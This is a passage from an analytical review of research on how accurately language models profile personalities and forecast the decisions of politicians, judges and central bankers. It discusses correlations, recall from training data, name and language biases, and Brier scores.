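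The questions people are asked also affect what they reveal. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) compared generic writing prompts with prompts designed to draw out a particular trait. The designed prompts gave more accurate scores because people's responses contained more information relevant to the trait. The diary instructions similarly asked people how they had behaved and felt. Much of the talk in the interviews was about firefighting, illness or injury, and a firefighter describing a house fire may give more information about the fire than about their own personality.

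Short questionnaires lower every correlation, but they can't explain why the interview correlations were so low. In the follow-up by Zhu and colleagues, the two openness questions had a reliability of only .43, which limits the correlation to about .66 (the square root of .43). GPT-5 mini's correlation was -.03, far below that limit. The conscientiousness questions had a reliability of .69, so correcting for unreliability raises the correlation only from .16 to .19.

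The models and the scoring differed too. Wright and colleagues averaged seven commercial models and asked them to answer personality questions as the person would. Zhu and colleagues asked directly for trait scores and used smaller, cheaper models one at a time, which loses the benefit of averaging. Finding out how much that matters would require running the seven-model procedure on the interviews, or GPT-5 mini alone on the diaries.

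The newest models in these studies date from 2025. Stronger ones have since appeared and may make fewer mistakes like the one about the sorority student, but poor reading is probably not the main obstacle now. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict direct evaluations of what people had written, the correlations averaged .83, so models can learn to judge a text much as a human evaluator does. Self-reports were harder to predict, presumably because people leave much of what they believe about themselves out of their writing.

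### Consistent scores and confident scores

All of these models give similar scores when run again on the same input, which makes their errors harder to notice. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on the same fifty interviews, the reliability of its trait scores ranged from .81 to 1.00.

Agreement between different models is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the study by Marengo and colleagues, extraversion ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o agreed at .83, but the two models' combined ratings agreed with users' self-ratings at only about .23 before correction. Both models presumably based their ratings on the same lively posts, so adding a third model trained on similar text would probably not improve accuracy much.

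Zhu and colleagues also had their models reason step by step about the speaker's tone and behaviour before scoring, but this did not consistently improve accuracy either. Agreement between models fell from .54–.76, depending on the trait, to .11–.34. The explanations read well, like the one about the sorority student, and a reader could easily mistake that for accuracy.

Piastra and Catellani asked GPT-4o to state its confidence in each rating and found no useful relation between confidence and accuracy. When they gave it fewer and fewer of each person's Twitter messages, the correlations between its ratings and the measured personality scores fell towards zero, but its stated confidence remained fairly high.

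On other tasks, a model's confidence can be a good guide to its accuracy. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o judged whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their online posts. On a scale where random guessing scores about .5, it scored around .5 on the texts it was least sure of and above .8 on those it was surest of. Party may be easier to judge because people write constantly about which opinions, musicians and cars go with which party, which gives models a lot of text to learn from, and far less about how a conscientious person describes a house fire.

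### Training on the right answers

The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini is the exception to these modest figures. From one interview about stress, it achieved a correlation of .72 for conscientiousness, well above what acquaintances usually achieve. A correlation that high is very unlikely to be a fluke in a test set of about 104 people, but it still needs an explanation.

The model may have learned to recognise groups. The 518 people came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injuries or trauma, first-year students and other adults. The groups are easy to tell apart from their interviews because, for example, firefighters talk about fires. If the groups differed in their average conscientiousness scores, a model could do well by predicting the average for each person's group, without learning anything about the individual. The averages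 might differ because firefighters see themselves differently from patients, or because the five studies recorded the answers differently.

Group differences would have to account for about half the variance in conscientiousness to produce the whole correlation of .72, since .72 squared is .52. That would be a very large difference, so they probably don't explain all of it. But another result in the same paper also suggests that they contribute. Zhu and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which software called an encoder turned each transcript into a list of numbers and a regression predicted the traits from those numbers. With one encoder, training on 82 people gave a correlation of .58 for conscientiousness, while training on all 414 gave .48. Learning subtle links between speech and character should take many examples, but 82 would be plenty for learning to tell firefighters from patients.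 Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that they had not tuned the regression properly, which is also plausible. Calculating the correlation separately within each of the five groups would show whether group differences inflated it.

Chawota and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models did best and zero-shot models worst, although every method had some validity. So training on known scores probably helps, even if by less than the .72 implies.

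### What a correlation means for one person

If a model's ratings and the true scores both follow a bell curve, the chance that the model puts a person in the correct half of a trait is

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. At *r* = .3, roughly the Facebook result, the model is right about 60 percent of the time. At *r* = .5, it is right about 67 percent of the time. A profile covers five traits, and if the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five in the correct half is only about 8 percent at .3 and 13 percent at .5.

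The size of the remaining error is just as discouraging. Someone who ignored the text and called everybody average would have a typical error of one standard deviation. Using the model's ratings as well as possible reduces this to

√(1 − *r*²)

standard deviations, which is 0.95 at *r* = .3 and 0.87 at *r* = .5. So the model removes about 5 percent of the error in one case and 13 percent in the other.

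The most extreme ratings need the largest correction. Suppose the model rates the fisheries minister two standard deviations above average for neuroticism, which would put her among the most anxious 2 or 3 percent of people. At *r* = .3, the best estimate of her true score is only 0.6 standard deviations above average (2 × .3), and the chance that she belongs in that top group is about 7 percent. At *r* = .5, the best estimate is one standard deviation above average and the chance is about 12 percent. A written profile will probably omit this adjustment and call her highly anxious, and the delegation will plan accordingly.

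These calculations also assume that someone has put the model's ratings on the right scale. Without that step, the ratings can be worse than no profile. GPT-4.1 mini's raw ratings of agreeableness in the interviews had a typical error (root mean square) of 1.71 points on the five-point scale. The people's own scores had a standard deviation of 1.13, so giving everyone the group's average score would have been much more accurate. The same was true for conscientiousness, even though the model ranked people best on that trait. Its typical error was 1.62 points, and the standard deviation was 1.30.

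### From volunteers to officials

For a profile based on a minister's speeches, the Facebook correlations of .2 to .3 are a better starting guess than the results of the diary studies. Speeches, like Facebook posts, are written for an audience, whereas the diary volunteers had little reason to impress anyone. The correlations for a minister may be lower still, because speechwriters often write her speeches, while the diarists and Facebook users chose their own words.

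A fisheries minister's job can mislead a model in the same way as the sorority student's busy week, but the effect lasts for years. She spends her days at harbour visits, receptions and negotiations, whether or not she enjoys company. A model given forty of her speeches, full of warm references to people she has met, may well rate her as extraverted. Ordinary volunteers choose at least part of their social lives, so those are better evidence of their personalities.

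Politicians may also be harder to tell apart. If few shy people go into politics, ministers will differ less in extraversion than the public does. This narrower range lowers the correlation between estimated and measured scores, even if the model's estimates are equally accurate for everyone. For example, if extraversion varied only 70 percent as much among ministers as among the public, a correlation of .5 would fall to about .37.

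Fine-tuning would be the obvious remedy, but few politicians have known personality scores to train on. A model trained on firefighters and patients might learn cues that mean something else in a parliamentary speech. The software that scored members of Congress had the same weakness.

A minister does, however, leave a record spanning years and many situations, which the interview study lacked, and some of it is unscripted. The most revealing parts of her dozen interviews are probably her answers about how she reached a decision or dealt with a defeat. If the result from Chawota and colleagues carries over, those answers should reveal more about her than her answer to a general question about fisheries policy. An analyst can't ask her to keep a diary but can look for the passages that most resemble one.

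The average profile of the minister's party is an especially important baseline, because models detect party cues well and may give a politician the temperament they associate with that side. This could produce a respectable correlation across a parliament without distinguishing between members of the same party.

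## What models say about named public figures

Unlike the volunteers with their diaries and Facebook posts, presidents, singers and chief executives already have reputations in a model's training text. A model can therefore describe their characters without reading anything they have said.

### Profiles from a name alone

Researchers were extracting reputations from text before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 Sudeep Bhatia and colleagues used news articles and some survey ratings to estimate how people would rate more than 6,600 famous people as leaders. The estimates closely matched survey participants' ratings of nearly 300 of them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *New Algorithmic Approach Predicts Strong Leaders* (2021). Many liberators and explorers scored high, while media celebrities scored low. Bhatia and colleagues stressed that they were measuring people's impressions of leaders,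 not how good those leaders actually were.

Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, did something similar for the Big Five personality traits. They started with 300 people with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. Each of 600 online raters filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire for each of ten figures, skipping any they didn't know. They dropped the 74 figures that fewer than ten raters recognised, leaving 226 with about 19 ratings each.

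They gave GPT-3 no text about these people. Instead, they extracted the model's embedding of each name, a list of 12,288 numbers that places the name close to words with related meanings. A regression then learned from the raters' scores how much weight to give each number:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₂₈₈x₁₂₂₈₈

With so many weights and only 226 people, an ordinary regression could fit the raters' scores perfectly and still predict poorly for anyone new. Cao and Kosinski therefore used a regression that penalises large weights and tested it on public figures left out of the fitting. Its predictions correlated with the average human ratings at between .78 for extraversion and .88 for openness. These correlations are corrected for the raters' unreliability; without the correction, they range from .70 to .80.

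Much of this accuracy comes from whether people like the figure. Raters' scores for likability and agreeableness correlated at .89, although the same raters gave both, which inflates the correlation. Cao and Kosinski therefore removed the variation explained by likability, birth year and gender, and predicted the remainder. The correlations fell to between .53 (emotional stability) and .70 (extraversion), or .43 to .61 uncorrected. These are still high, but the controls did not include occupation. The figures with the highest predicted openness were mostly artists, and those with the lowest were mostly autocrats and conservative politicians. Accuracy that comes from distinguishing occupations would not help an analyst compare two ministers.

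Six months later, Cao and Kosinski's *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024) replaced the regression with direct questions to ChatGPT-4. For each figure and questionnaire item, they asked how far "most people" would agree that the person was, for example, extraverted and enthusiastic. They started a new session for every question and repeated the procedure ten times. The model's answers correlated with the average human ratings at between .76 for openness and .87 for agreeableness, without any training on those ratings. ChatGPT-3.5's correlations were lower, from .25 to .77.

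A single human rater's scores correlated with the average at .56 to .66, so ChatGPT-4 matched the average better than a typical rater did. The model's training text contains the views of many people, so its answer resembles an average of raters' scores more than one person's opinion.

Both studies used reputation as the criterion. The raters were members of the public, and the prompt for ChatGPT-4 was explicitly about what most people think. The oddest example is the Zodiac Killer, whom police have never identified. Enough raters recognised the name to keep him in the sample, and he was among the ten most introverted figures in the results from both the GPT-3 regression and ChatGPT-4. He may well be introverted, but neither the public ratings nor the model results could be based on evidence of his actual personality.

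Cao and Kosinski accept that what people write about public figures may not reflect the figures' actual personalities, but argue that a collective impression often contains some truth. If so, a model that closely matches a person's reputation can be somewhat accurate about the person. Nobody has measured how well the crowd's average rating of politicians' agreeableness correlates with their true agreeableness, but suppose the correlation is .50. A model that matches the crowd at .80, and has no other information, will then correlate with the true trait at .50 × .80, or .40, which would be respectable.

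The sample also makes the task easier because it includes both serial killers and Mother Teresa. If reputations varied only half as much among politicians as in this group, and the model's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of .80 would fall to about .55. ChatGPT-4's profiles were also slightly closer to the human ones for figures with more page views, even though everyone in the sample was famous. Seventy-four figures were excluded because too few raters recognised them, and most fisheries ministers would have been excluded for the same reason.

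### Sentences from German politicians

Birkenmaier and Lechner worked from politicians' words instead of their names, using parliamentary speeches, interviews and Facebook posts from 2017 to 2024 by 46 leaders of German parties and parliamentary groups. They looked in individual sentences for agency, meaning assertiveness and a will to lead, and communion, meaning empathy and compassion. Three people labelled 1,000 sentences as agency, communion or neither, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between .70 and .78 for the two traits. The coders then labelled more examples of each kind, and Birkenmaier and Lechner compared several methods with the human labels.

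They scored the methods with macro-F1. For each category, this measure combines the share of the method's labels that are right with the share of true examples that the method finds. It then averages the results across categories. A perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.76 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller language model, fine-tuned on labelled sentences | 0.70 |
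| Support vector machine, trained on word counts | 0.63 |
| Llama 3-8B, prompted | about 0.60 |

The two large prompted models performed best, but prompting can't fully explain their results, because the small Llama model was also prompted and came last. The support vector machine is the most similar to the software that scored members of Congress. When its prompt included examples, DeepSeek-V3 correctly classified all eighteen simple test sentences, such as "I am a born leader".

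Real speech is harder because most sentences contain no strong cue to either trait. Of the coders' 1,000 sentences, 94 percent had none, and only about 26 had a strong cue to agency. But in the sets used to score the methods, only a third or a half of the sentences had no cue. If a model found 77 percent of those 26 sentences and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other 974, it would flag about 20 real examples of agency and 49 false ones.

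False flags matter less if they are equally common for every politician, because they then raise everyone's score by the same amount. However, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that classification errors are seldom random and often correlate with other variables. They re-analysed three published studies, including this one, using many defensible combinations of methods, and found that the results varied with the combination.

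Party could be a confounding variable. DeepSeek-V3 found communion in 19 percent of sentences by politicians from Die Linke, a left-wing party, and in about 6 percent of those by politicians from the far-right AfD and the liberal FDP. Birkenmaier and Lechner had expected left-wing politicians to express more compassion, so they count this as evidence of validity. But party platforms could also explain both this gap and the distrust in far-right leaders' speeches, so a fairer test would compare politicians within the same party.

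Birkenmaier and Lechner claim to measure only the personality that politicians project. That limit matters because the politicians' social media posts contained significantly more communion (warmth and concern for others) than their interviews did. The politicians' underlying personalities probably didn't differ between the two settings, but they or their staff had time to choose the words of the posts and knew who would read them.

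### Separating recall from inference

A model can usually classify an isolated sentence without working out who said it, so training-data recall is not a big problem for the German study. It is a much bigger problem for a full profile based on forty speeches with the speaker's name attached, because the model may simply repeat a biographer's account.

The easiest check is to ask the model for a second profile from the name alone. Any accuracy in this profile must come from recall, so a profile based on the speeches has to be more accurate to show that the speeches contributed anything. Cao and Kosinski's studies show how accurate a profile from the name alone can be when it is scored against the person's reputation.

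Testers can also hide the name, but famous speakers are hard to disguise. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li generated interviews based on public information about real people and removed the names. Some models still identified the person in a substantial minority of cases without searching the web. The subjects had answered questions on Reddit, and most were probably far less famous than a head of government. Telling a model to ignore what it has learned may not work either. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that neither masking nor instructions stopped models from recalling past economic figures.

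Researchers in finance worry that models remember share prices, so they have begun to test how well anonymization works. The benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) hides a company's name, the date, both or neither, and has ten attackers try to recover them. They recovered both at most 1.5 percent of the time. The procedure in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) replaces identifying details with placeholders, checks whether anyone could still identify the company, and paraphrases the text if so. Paraphrasing would be a poor choice for speeches because it might change words that reveal character, such as a minister's habit of saying "absolutely".

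Even replacing names removes some information along with the clue to the speaker's identity. If a profile gets worse after masking, the tester needs to know which loss was responsible. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) has a neat solution, which is to repeat the test on an older model whose training ended before the events in question. That model has nothing to recall, so any loss it suffers must come from the missing information:

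effect of recall = loss for the newer model − loss for the older model

Suppose masking lowers the correlation between profiles and colleagues' ratings by .20 for a model trained after a group of ministers became well known, and by .05 for one trained before. The difference of .15 is due to recall if both models depend equally on the masked details when they read a speech, which is doubtful if one of them is several years older.

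Testing on little-known officials avoids most of these difficulties, provided the tester confirms that the model has nothing to recall about them. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, ran such a check before an experiment on three Spanish party leaders. They asked the model twenty times about each leader and about three control names (two invented people and a meaningless code). It recognised each leader and named the right party every time, and it never recognised a control. Finding a criterion is harder, because voters can't rate someone they have never heard of. The test would need self-reports or colleagues' ratings, like those the British local politicians provided.

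Testers can also use speeches given after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. The training text can't include those speeches, but it may still include a great deal about the speaker. This approach works best for people who became prominent after the cutoff, or for testing whether a profile predicts later events. Testers also have to switch off web search so the model can't look up what happened after the cutoff.

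### The wrong name on the right words

The most direct way to compare the influence of text and reputation is to put the wrong name on the speeches. A model that relied only on the speeches would give them the same score under every name. If it rates the fisheries minister's speeches 4 out of 5 for agreeableness with no name attached, but 2 under the name of a notoriously rude colleague, the name has lowered the rating by two points.

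Researchers have run this kind of experiment on political statements, measuring attitudes instead of personality. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), Vallejo Vera and Driggers had each model label 200 statements five times, once without a party name and once with each of four Austrian party names. The party name changed the labels. It had also changed them in an earlier experiment with human coders, who judged statements more kindly when they appeared to come from the Greens and more harshly when they appeared to come from the far-right FPÖ.

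The same thing happens with individual politicians. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers sixteen models and 1.9 billion data points in which only the name varied. According to Yeste and colleagues' summary, the models penalised right-wing politicians and favoured left-wing ones. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), the effect was smaller with fictional names, which suggests that part of it came from what the models had learned about the real people. Such a bias would probably affect personality ratings too, because likability and agreeableness were hard to separate in Cao and Kosinski's data.

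The Spanish experiment is the most thorough of these. Yeste and colleagues took 1,075 posts by Pedro Sánchez (centre-left), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) and Santiago Abascal (radical right), replaced the leaders' and parties' names with placeholders, and had the model gpt-oss-20b judge the posts while playing 791 invented citizens. Each citizen in a post's audience saw it four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. On a scale from -1 (rejection) to 1 (support), adding Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered support by 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19.

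The text made a much bigger difference than the name. With no name attached, Sánchez's posts averaged 0.47 and Abascal's -0.35. Yeste and colleagues concede that the model may have recognised some of the writers from what they said, but did not test for this. If the model was responding only to the words, the result would be encouraging for anyone who wants profiles based on evidence.

Wrong names also create contradictions, such as an opposition leader speaking for the government. At least 46 percent of the posts were implausible under one or more of the names. These implausible pairings had the largest penalties, so some of the drop may come from the mismatch. A test of personality profiles could reduce this problem by swapping names only between people in similar jobs, such as the fisheries ministers of two neighbouring countries.

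### Language and the choice of model

Recall is a bigger problem because the reputation a model recalls depends partly on the language of the question. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, in English and in Mandarin. The questions came from opinion surveys and included whether the leader could get things done or inspired fear. Each leader received a score from -1 (unfavourable) to 1 (favourable).

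All eight models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin. Averaged across the models, these leaders' scores rose from -0.07 in English to 0.10 in Mandarin. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that models distinguish less between democratic and authoritarian leaders in Mandarin, and suggest that the text available in that language may be closer to official views. However, democratic leaders' average scores rose too, from 0.11 to 0.21. More than half of the change therefore seems to be a general tendency to answer more favourably in Mandarin, and the gap between the two groups actually widened slightly in two of the models. (One of those two, Grok 3 Beta, refused so often that its scores are hard to interpret.)

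An analyst who asks about the same minister in two languages may get two different accounts of her. Repeating the question in one language won't reveal this difference. ChatGPT-4's ratings of public figures had a reliability of at least .95 over ten runs, but all ten were in English. Asking in several languages would better show how uncertain the profile is.

Changing the model can affect how a public figure is described as much as changing the language. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares how different models describe politically prominent people in the six official UN languages, and concludes that a model's stance appears to reflect the worldview of its makers. Averaging several models from the same country might therefore fail to remove a bias they share.

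Refusals can also distort a profile by leaving out some traits more than others. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), models were more likely to avoid applying "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical" to candidates than "tenacious", "popular" and "divisive". Safety training may be the reason, but the researchers could not establish this. A profile with such gaps will cover a politician's drive but include little about her competence or honesty, which might matter more to a delegation.

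### Old reputations

The reputation a model recalls can also be out of date because, as Cao and Kosinski point out, a change in people's opinion of a public figure won't reach the model until its next round of training. Yeste and colleagues could look for this delay because Spain's public polling institute asks people every month to rate the party leaders. They compared the invented citizens' reactions to the leaders' names with 48 of these polls, from April 2022 to October 2026.

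The model's training text ended in June 2024. In all 23 polls up to that month, left-wing, centrist and right-wing respondents each ranked the three leaders in the same order as the invented citizens with similar views. Among right-wing respondents, the rankings continued to match until December 2024, but since then they have matched in only 4 of 20 polls. Real right-wing voters had moved towards Abascal, while the invented ones still preferred Feijóo.

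Matching the order of three well-known leaders is a fairly easy test, since anyone who follows Spanish politics could guess that left-wing voters prefer Sánchez. Yeste and colleagues also caution that the comparison can't prove the cutoff caused the mismatch. They used a single model, and the break came six months after its training text ended. Repeating the experiment with a similar model trained on text from 2026 would help settle this. If the invented right-wing citizens then moved towards Abascal as the real ones did, old training text would be the likely explanation.

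## Predicting what a particular decision-maker will do

Researchers have to check forecasts against actual decisions, because how accurately a profile describes someone doesn't determine how well it predicts what they will do. Forecasts are easiest to test for officials who vote in public, since each leaves a long list of dated yes-or-no choices.

### Legislators and the party line

Suppose a member of the minister's party has voted 200 times in parliament. A rule that he always votes with his party predicts 188 of those votes correctly, and a language model given his psychological profile predicts 190. The two-vote gap could easily be due to chance. If the two methods disagreed on 14 votes, for instance, the model would have been right on eight and the party rule on six. Even if neither method were better, the model would be right on eight or more of those 14 votes about 40 percent of the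 time, the same as the chance of getting eight or more heads in 14 coin tosses.

The 12 votes on which he broke with the party are much more informative. The party rule misses all of them by definition. The profile correctly predicted eight, with six false alarms on votes where he was loyal. Picking 14 votes at random would catch, on average, fewer than one rebellion, so this profile would be a very good guide to his rebellions even though it hardly changed the total. Another profile could reach the same total of 190 by predicting two rebellions correctly and missing the other ten. A party whip, who has to know the numbers before a vote, would much rather have the first profile.

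Accuracy figures for simulated legislators are hard to interpret without knowing how well the party rule does on the same votes. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) simulates members of the US House of Representatives from their personal details, constituencies and voting histories, and predicts about 92 percent of votes correctly. Many votes in Congress are also barely contested, which makes them easier to predict. *Party Matters* (2018) excluded about 42 percent of bills because fewer than 1 percent of legislators opposed them.

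Helm, Chen and colleagues did include the party rule in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2026). They had a Llama model write tweets in each member's name answering twenty questions about a bill, drawing on the member's real earlier tweets. Software then predicted each member's vote from the votes of the members whose generated tweets were most similar. The model's training text ended in March 2023, and the House voted on nearly all of the study's 13 bills in or after that month. The median accuracy was 87 percent, compared with 88 percent for the party rule. Both methods required other members' votes on the same bill, so they filled in a missing vote rather than forecasting one.

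Helm and colleagues also tried to predict senators' votes against their party. For four bills that went on to the Senate, they gave each senator a "flip score", which rose with the similarity between the senator's invented tweets and those of a House member from the same party who had crossed party lines. Their fitted line estimates that senators with the lowest score crossed about 10 percent of the time and those with the highest about 32 percent. A lobbyist could use a difference like that. But the result pools both parties and all four bills, and senators automatically scored zero if nobody from their party had crossed in the House. The score may therefore partly reflect which party was split on which bill, rather than which senators were likely to rebel.

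An older test avoids this problem by staying within one party. In June 2022, 15 Republican senators joined the Democrats to pass a gun-safety law. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) used answers from ChatGPT, whose training text ended in September 2021, to score each senator on gun control. The scores helped explain which Republicans voted for the law, even after controlling for how conservative their overall voting records were. This is evidence that a model can distinguish between members of the same party, but it covers only one vote, and the researchers fitted their formula to the result instead of forecasting it. The test also concerns the senators' publicly recorded positions on guns, not their personalities.

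The European Parliament should be a harder case, because its members answer to both a national party and a European group, which sometimes disagree. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated how 710 members would vote on 47 important votes in 2024, all held after the stated training cutoff of its best-performing model, Llama3-70B. The model was given each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, group and national party, along with a speech on the proposal from each group, with names removed. Its weighted F1 score, which gives common answers more weight, was 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always predicting a vote in favour.

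Most of the improvement seems to have come from party. A smaller model scored 0.681 when given only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with all the details. Replacing the list of details with a summary of the member's Wikipedia page slightly lowered the larger model's score, to 0.779, so a fuller account of the person did not help. The model also almost never predicted an abstention, which is often how a member avoids choosing between party and group. Its simulated members disagreed with their national parties nearly as often as real members do, but Kreutner and colleagues do not show that the same members disagreed on the same votes.

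Other studies report the same difficulty. The US model in *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (2025) performed poorly when Republicans voted against their party, and the language model in *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026) was worst at capturing differences among the Social Democrats.

### How sure the forecast is

A whip would also like to know how likely each rebellion is. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. The Brier score measures the quality of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better.

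The table scores four ways of forecasting whether the invented legislator would rebel on each of his 200 votes. The last two use the profile that flagged 14 votes, eight of which were rebellions.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 percent on every vote | 0.060 |
| 6 percent on every vote | 0.056 |
| 100 percent on the 14 flagged votes, 0 percent on the rest | 0.050 |
| 50 percent on the 14 flagged votes, 2 percent on the rest | 0.037 |

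The last figure comes from 14 flagged votes, four rebellions that the profile missed, and 182 loyal votes that it left unflagged:

(14 × 0.50² + 4 × 0.98² + 182 × 0.02²) ÷ 200 = 0.037

The last two forecasts use the same information, but the less confident one scores better because it better matches how often the flags are right. Calibration isn't enough, though. The forecaster who said 6 percent every time was perfectly calibrated, since 12 of the 200 votes were rebellions, but couldn't tell the whip which votes to worry about.

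Scoring forecasts this way requires many forecasts, each with a date and a numerical probability. If an analyst gives the minister a 40 percent chance of accepting the catch cut, her decision alone can't show that the analyst was wrong. Langer's "rather remote" can't be given a Brier score because it isn't a number, and Winter and his colleagues published predictions for only two leaders.

### Judges

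US Supreme Court justices' votes are fairly predictable, even though they have no party whips and keep their seats for life, which should leave them freer to vote their own views. According to *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023), the Court reverses about 60 percent of the rulings it reviews, so always predicting a win for the side that appealed would be right about 60 percent of the time. In *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2014) correctly predicted 70.9 percent of more than 68,000 votes between 1953 and 2013, using a statistical model and only information from before each decision.

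Newer technology has improved on this only a little. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of decisions, filings and hearings, and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of cases correctly, while the crowd in a public forecasting contest got 80 percent of votes and 76 percent of cases. The figure for votes is the relevant one for profiling a single justice, and the crowd did better on it. A model can do better on cases than on votes because a mistake about one justice often leaves the majority unchanged. A term has only about sixty argued cases, so the model's six-point lead on cases amounts to three or four cases.

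Stiglitz reports that the model is well calibrated. He also trained a version without the oral argument transcripts, and found that the transcripts had helped a great deal with two justices and hardly at all with three others. A justice's hostile question can reveal how that justice is leaning in the case, but that is different from knowing the justice's character, and the question comes too late for anyone who needs the forecast before the hearing.

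On the US Supreme Court, ideology helps predict votes much as party does in a legislature. *Predicting the Court*, an evaluation of language models as forecasters, found that much of their accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment. The models also predicted too many ideological splits. Colleagues' votes are another strong baseline. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) tested an algorithm that predicted a justice's vote from the other justices' votes and the Court's past record, without any information about the law or the content of the case. It did better than legal experts had.

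*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a profile by itself. Ten language models read earlier opinions by eleven justices and scored the justices on fourteen questions, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose. Each model then received the facts of a case, the legal question and a justice's scores, but no name, and had to predict that justice's answer. The 110 test cases each had one majority opinion and one dissent, which gave opposite answers. A model without a profile has to give the same answer for both, so it scores exactly 50 percent. With profiles, the models averaged 61.7 percent, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 71.2 percent.

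All the cases dated from June 2025 or earlier, and the models came out in 2026, so recall from training data complicates the result. Without a profile, the models gave the Court's actual answer 91 percent of the time. With one, they predicted 83 percent of the majority authors correctly but only 41 percent of the dissenters, apparently because they kept returning to the ruling they remembered. Recall may also have helped them if they recognised a justice from the scores and remembered how that justice had voted. Repeating the test on cases decided after the models' training cutoffs would remove both effects.

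Zheng and colleagues tested whether the profiles helped only by revealing the justices' politics. When they dropped the question about conservatism and liberalism, the gain over 50 percent fell only from 11.9 to 10.1 points. But several of the remaining questions, such as whether the law should correct structural disadvantages, also divide American conservatives from liberals. A stricter control would give the model the profile of another justice from the same ideological camp. If accuracy barely fell, that would suggest the profile helps mainly by indicating which camp the justice belongs to.

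### Central bankers

The committee that sets US interest rates meets eight times a year, and two projects have simulated its meetings. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to play the committee's real members. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gave its simulated members economic indicators and the central bank's survey of business conditions, then had them debate and vote. Its best version got 93.75 percent of the decisions in 2023 and 2024 right, which works out at 15 of 16 meetings.

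Those two years had long runs of similar decisions. Someone who always predicted that the committee would repeat its last choice to raise, cut or hold rates would have been right at 12 of the 16 meetings. News reports of all 16 were also available well before the study appeared, so a recent model's training data could have included the outcomes.

The score is even weaker evidence about individual members. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) criticises earlier work for treating the committee as a single actor, and instead gives each simulated member a leaning towards higher or lower rates. That is sensible, but only two members cast dissenting votes in 2023 and 2024, so a rule that everyone votes with the chair would have been almost perfect. To improve on that rule, a profile would have to predict which members would dissent and at which meetings.

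### What a private interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; since revised using newer models) studied people who, unlike these officials, had been interviewed for the research. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 ordinary American adults for about two hours about their childhoods, families, work and opinions. The participants then answered a long survey of social attitudes and played five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with another player. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict each person's answers from different kinds of information.

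The error in the last column is the average distance between the predicted choice and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers right | Error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer, or its average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
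| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The interviews clearly improved predictions of people's attitudes but not of their choices in the games, where the model could have done just as well by ignoring the individual. Like choices in the games, a minister's decisions have real consequences, so the games may be the better guide to what a profile of her could achieve, although sharing a few dollars is very different from cutting a fishing quota.

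Researchers often divide such accuracy figures by the participants' own consistency. On that scale the interview scores 87 percent (69.4 ÷ 79.5), but demographics alone score 76, so 87 percent does not indicate a near-perfect copy of the person. For the Big Five, the interview gave a correlation of .83, far above the figure of about .3 from Facebook posts, but demographics gave .73. Like Hermann's .84, the study's correlations seem to be calculated across traits within each person, so a generic profile already does well.

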